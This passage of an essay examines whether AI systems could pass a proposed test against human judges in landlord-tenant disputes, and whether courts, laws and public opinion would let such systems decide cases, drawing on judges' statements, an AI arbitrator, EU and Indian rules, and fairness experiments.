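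3. The system hears every dispute. One of 20 serving judges hears the same dispute separately, and a coin toss decides who goes first. Each may question the parties and witnesses by video for up to an hour.
4. The system and the judge each state what happened, decide who wins and give reasons in at most 1,500 words.
5. The organisers compare the findings of fact with what really happened. Clerks check every citation, and a lawyer for the losing side writes a short reply. Five retired judges, who don't know who wrote which decision, then vote on whether the result and reasons are acceptable.
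6. The system passes if its share of correct findings and its share of acceptable decisions are each no more than five percentage points below the judges' shares.
7. It makes no difference whether any court uses the system. If the contests stop before a system has passed, the question is void.

The coin toss decides the order of the hearings because witnesses will have had practice by the second one. The retired judges vote on whether a decision is acceptable, even if they would have decided differently, so a hard case can have more than one passing answer.

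The five-point margin allows for luck. If the system and the judges were each right 90% of the time, chance alone would leave the system more than five points behind on that measure in roughly one contest in 20. But a system that really was five points worse would pass that part of the test about half the time. More disputes would allow a smaller margin, but 200 disputes already require 400 hearings.

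The test leaves out much, including sentencing, remorse and whether the losing party felt heard. Criminal and family courts would each need a separate question. Forecasters could predict the gap between the system and the judges at each contest, as well as the year in which a system first passes. They would then learn every two years how far off they had been.

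## Would courts let a capable system decide cases, and when?

A system could pass the landlord-and-tenant contest and never decide a real case, because judges and legislators would first have to allow it. Many senior judges who say that machines will not replace them soon, or ever, are talking about what courts should permit, and some of them already think well of the technology.

### Why judges refuse

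Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful". He now uses a secure chatbot to check his finished judgments for inconsistencies, and Rozenberg, in *Judging AI*, quotes him as finding it "remarkably effective". But under his October 2026 position statement, quoted by Legal Cheek, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". A judge has to review every output and remains fully accountable. The ban on AI deciding cases applies however accurate the AI is.

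India's judges take a similar position. According to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026), Chief Justice Surya Kant said in October that decisions must always remain with the judge. In a speech covered by Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, former chief justice D.Y. Chandrachud said that a language model has not taken an oath, as a judge has, and does not lose sleep over an innocent man in custody. He also said that a judge explains the decision and answers for it on appeal.

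Apart from the lost sleep, which is about feeling, the reasons concern the office of judge. Chandrachud described a trial court in Andhra Pradesh that relied on four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. The Supreme Court held that deciding a case this way was misconduct, not merely an error. The human judge did not prevent the mistake, but the Supreme Court could hold the judge responsible for it.

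*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, in Scottish Legal News, reports two objections from the retired UK Supreme Court justice. He says AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise, and he predicts that people will accept losing to a machine less readily than losing to a human being. The second objection would apply even if the machine's decision were right, but public attitudes can change, so it gives little support to ruling out AI judges permanently.

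Chief Justice John Roberts of the United States also gave reasons of both kinds in 2023, when he predicted that human judges would be around for a while. He thought that much in court can depend on something like a trembling voice, and he noted that the public still considers human decisions fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) report in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that in 2017 he was asked whether he could foresee smart machines assisting with fact-finding or even judicial decisions. "It's a day that's here," he replied. The question was only about assistance, which some American courts were already getting from software that recommended sentences.

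### Judges who expect machine decisions

Sir Geoffrey Vos, whom Birss is due to succeed as Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), told Scottish judges in April that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as people do (Vos, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*). He expects courts to use them at first only if the parties agree, but thinks that agreement will quickly become automatic because a machine will be much faster and cheaper. His forecast is based mainly on economics, and he gave no date and cited no test of reliability.

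Vos would still keep human judges for final appeals about basic rights. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, he argued, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the result. He concluded that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after legislators have debated and changed the law. In February he had warned that the public would not accept a fully automated justice system, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*. He does expect people to accept AI decisions on routine questions.

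Some of those questions would come from disputes between landlords and tenants. Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports that Vos told housing lawyers AI was "ideally suited" to sorting out payment data in rent disputes. That task is easier than deciding how far to believe a tenant's account.

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, said in November 2026 that courts might eventually accept some automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially if the parties agree. His colleague Lord Briggs thinks judges shouldn't settle the matter. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), he calls it a "democratic question" for the people, and taxpayers in particular, to answer. This would avoid a conflict of interest, because judges would otherwise be deciding whether machines may replace them.

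Herbert Dixon, a retired judge from Washington, DC, says in ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* that public acceptance is the biggest issue at the moment. He expects machine judges to gain acceptance gradually, but not within his generation. They would probably begin with short proceedings based on documents, where nobody has to decide whether a witness is credible. Dixon and Vos agree on where machine judging would start, but they seem to disagree about how soon the public will accept it.

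### An AI arbitrator and an imaginary judge

The closest thing to a machine judge now in use works outside the courts, in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that organises such cases, announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that parties could use its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards (arbitrators' decisions) and refined it with help from arbitrators and lawyers.

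The association's own page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes how a case proceeds:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes.
2. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues. Both sides can comment.
3. A human arbitrator reviews the summaries and comments and edits the list of issues. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
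4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it if necessary, then finalises and issues it.

A person therefore makes the final decision, so the product's name overstates what the system does. The association considers the system unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026). A dispute like the one over the tenant's carpet would therefore be unsuitable even if it were about construction.

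Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that no case had reached an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use the system. The association claims that the system cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%. In the spring, these figures could only have come from tests or unfinished cases. The association calls them early results on its page but does not say how many disputes they cover.

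This arrangement resembles the first stage of Volokh's plan, in which a program only drafts opinions for human judges. The association could publish how often its arbitrators change a draft. A low number might mean the drafts are good or that the arbitrators are not reading them closely. To tell which, the association could plant errors in some practice drafts and see how many arbitrators catch them. At present the parties never see the draft award, so they can't tell how much of the final version is the arbitrator's own work.

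Estonia's widely reported AI judge never existed. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the country was building an AI to decide small claims under €7,000, and many people repeated the story, including Chen and colleagues in 2022. That year Estonia's Ministry of Justice called the report misleading and said that it had no such project. The ministry was interested in automating procedural steps, such as orders to pay undisputed debts. The story is therefore not evidence that courts have begun to hand over decisions to AI.

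### What the law allows

Existing laws restrict machine judges, however capable they are. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that helps courts interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act, which Vos quotes, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An explanatory passage in the Act states that a human must make the final decision. These rules don't stop judges from using AI for research or drafts.

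The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more direct. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects if those decisions are "based solely on automated processing". There are exceptions, including explicit consent and laws that authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. These exceptions are close to the conditions that Vos set. It is also unclear how much work a person must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. An hour spent checking one draft is plainly enough for a judge to have decided the case, but signing forty drafts in an hour probably isn't.

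Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also covers many countries outside the EU, entitles people to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". Vos finds it extremely difficult to say whether a machine could ever be one. For example, a company might be able to change the machine's behaviour with an update, which no one can do to a judge. He expects courts to work out the effect of all these provisions over time and thinks legislators may come under pressure to amend them.

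The AI Committee of India's Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026 that would cover the use of AI in every court, from the Supreme Court down to trial courts and tribunals. Business Standard reports that the draft permits AI for case management, transcription, translation and research. It forbids using AI to assess a person's risk for bail or to determine whether a witness is credible. It also bars opaque systems wherever rights or liberty are at stake, and proposes a public record of the tools courts use and a database of incidents.

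Under these rules, software could transcribe the tenant's evidence and find the deposit statute, but the judge alone would decide whether to believe her about the dates. This restriction does little harm to accuracy at present, because language models are no better than people at spotting lies. If a machine became much better at it than judges are, the rule would keep decisions in human hands but make them less accurate than they could be. The regulations are still a draft, and Chandrachud wants them to include a way for litigants to challenge AI errors.

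### Would people think it fair?

Sumption and Roberts both appeal to public opinion, which Chen and colleagues measured in two experiments in 2020 and 2021. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read a short story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail before a drug trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker, either a person or an algorithm, was described as highly competent and always decided against him.

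The story also varied in two other ways. John either got a hearing, where he could speak and the decision-maker could assess his credibility and emotions, or he didn't. The decision was either traceable, meaning it followed a flowchart that let anyone work out how much each factor had mattered, or not traceable. With three kinds of case and two options for each of the other three features, there were 24 versions. Participants rated how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7.

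They rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower on average. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people, and found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points, and a traceable decision raised them by 0.30. Neither effect was detectably different for human and AI judges. Adding up these averages gives the following approximate ratings, compared with a human judge who offers neither:

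| Procedure | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, not traceable | 0 | −0.58 |
| Hearing only | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Traceable only | +0.30 | −0.28 |
| Hearing and traceable | +0.58 | 0 |

An AI judge matches a human judge only when the AI offers a hearing and a traceable decision and the human offers neither. If both offer the same procedure, the gap remains. The first situation could arise in practice, because human judges decide some matters from written documents alone and machine hearings might be cheap. A tenant, for example, might have to choose between a human judge who only reads her file and an AI judge that lets her speak.

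The experiment tested whether someone could trace the decision and see how changing a factor would alter it. It did not test written reasons, so the 0.30 points do not measure their value. A language model can write fluent reasons for a ruling, but it does not come with a flowchart of how it reached the ruling.

Chen and colleagues also examined what might explain the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for only 12%, and his opportunity to voice his arguments for 2%. If this is right, people might come to accept machine judges with a good record, even if they don't think the machines understand them. But the calculation depends on a strong assumption that can't be checked with the data.

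The experiments have other limits. A person who reads about John's loss may react less strongly than one who has just lost her deposit. Everyone took part before ChatGPT was released, and attitudes may have changed since. Vos thinks younger people are less hostile to machine decisions, but offered no survey to support this.

More recent experiments suggest that human review may be enough to make people see algorithm-assisted decisions as being as fair as human ones. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants evaluate decisions by a person, an algorithm, or a person who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the reviewer did very little. It eliminated the gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals.

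The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Lord Sales said that the more reliable AI seems, the more readily people will accept its answers, until the human in charge merely approves them. He also fears that judges who let machines do their research and writing will lose the ability to notice a wrong answer. Birss's rule that a judge must approve every output is therefore only as good as the judge's checking. A court could satisfy the public, and perhaps the rule, while machines in effect decided most of its cases.

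### Small claims before criminal trials

Courts may be tempted to use machines in small claims before the machines fully understand the cases, because people often face a long wait otherwise. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of claims from people without lawyers, who can now have AI draft a claim in seconds. Court staff and judges need far longer just to read it, and he doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more staff and judges. India already has about 56 million pending cases, according to Chandrachud, and a district judge there handles about 2,200 on average. A machine judge could still help someone who would otherwise wait years for a human judge, even if it isn't as good as a good human judge.

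Mistakes in small claims also do less harm, and a human judge could correct them on appeal. This safeguard is limited, though, because few people would appeal over a deposit. The machine could decide whether the landlord met his 30-day deadline and refer the argument about the carpet to a person. It would need very little understanding of the tenant to do this well.

Consent could be a weak safeguard too. Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to the association's AI arbitrator before any dispute arises. If other services copied this, a landlord could put a similar clause in every lease, and a tenant who needed somewhere to live would sign it. That would hardly be the informed consent that Vos wants. A fairer rule would let the tenant choose after the dispute had begun, without a much longer wait for a human judge.

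Courts have been slow to adopt changes less controversial than machine judges. In 2016 Briggs recommended a committee to write rules for online courts. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2022, but by May 2026 the committee had still not issued any final rules. A law allowing machine judges could easily take as long. Arbitration may move faster because it depends more on the parties' agreement. Fully automated decisions will probably appear there first, and before any system can pass a test with live witnesses.

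Criminal courts, by contrast, might not let a system decide cases until long after it was able to. No appeal can give back years spent in prison. A defendant's consent would also be doubtful if he were in custody and could get an earlier trial by choosing the machine. One of Chandrachud's tests for AI in court is that a probability score must never determine a person's liberty, and Vos wants people to make the final decisions on basic rights. These objections would remain even if the machine convicted fewer innocent people than judges do.

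American criminal courts already use risk scores from software that understands very little. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider such a score when sentencing a defendant. ABA Journal reports that more than 60 American jurisdictions use some kind of risk tool before trial. The judge remains responsible for the decision, at least formally.

The public may be less of an obstacle to going further than judges are. In the first experiment on John Smith, the fairness gap was not detectably larger for his prison sentence than for his camera. Some judges believe that only someone who has taken an oath and can answer for the decision should be able to send a person to prison. A legislature that agreed with them could keep machines from convicting anyone for decades after the machines had become better at it than judges.
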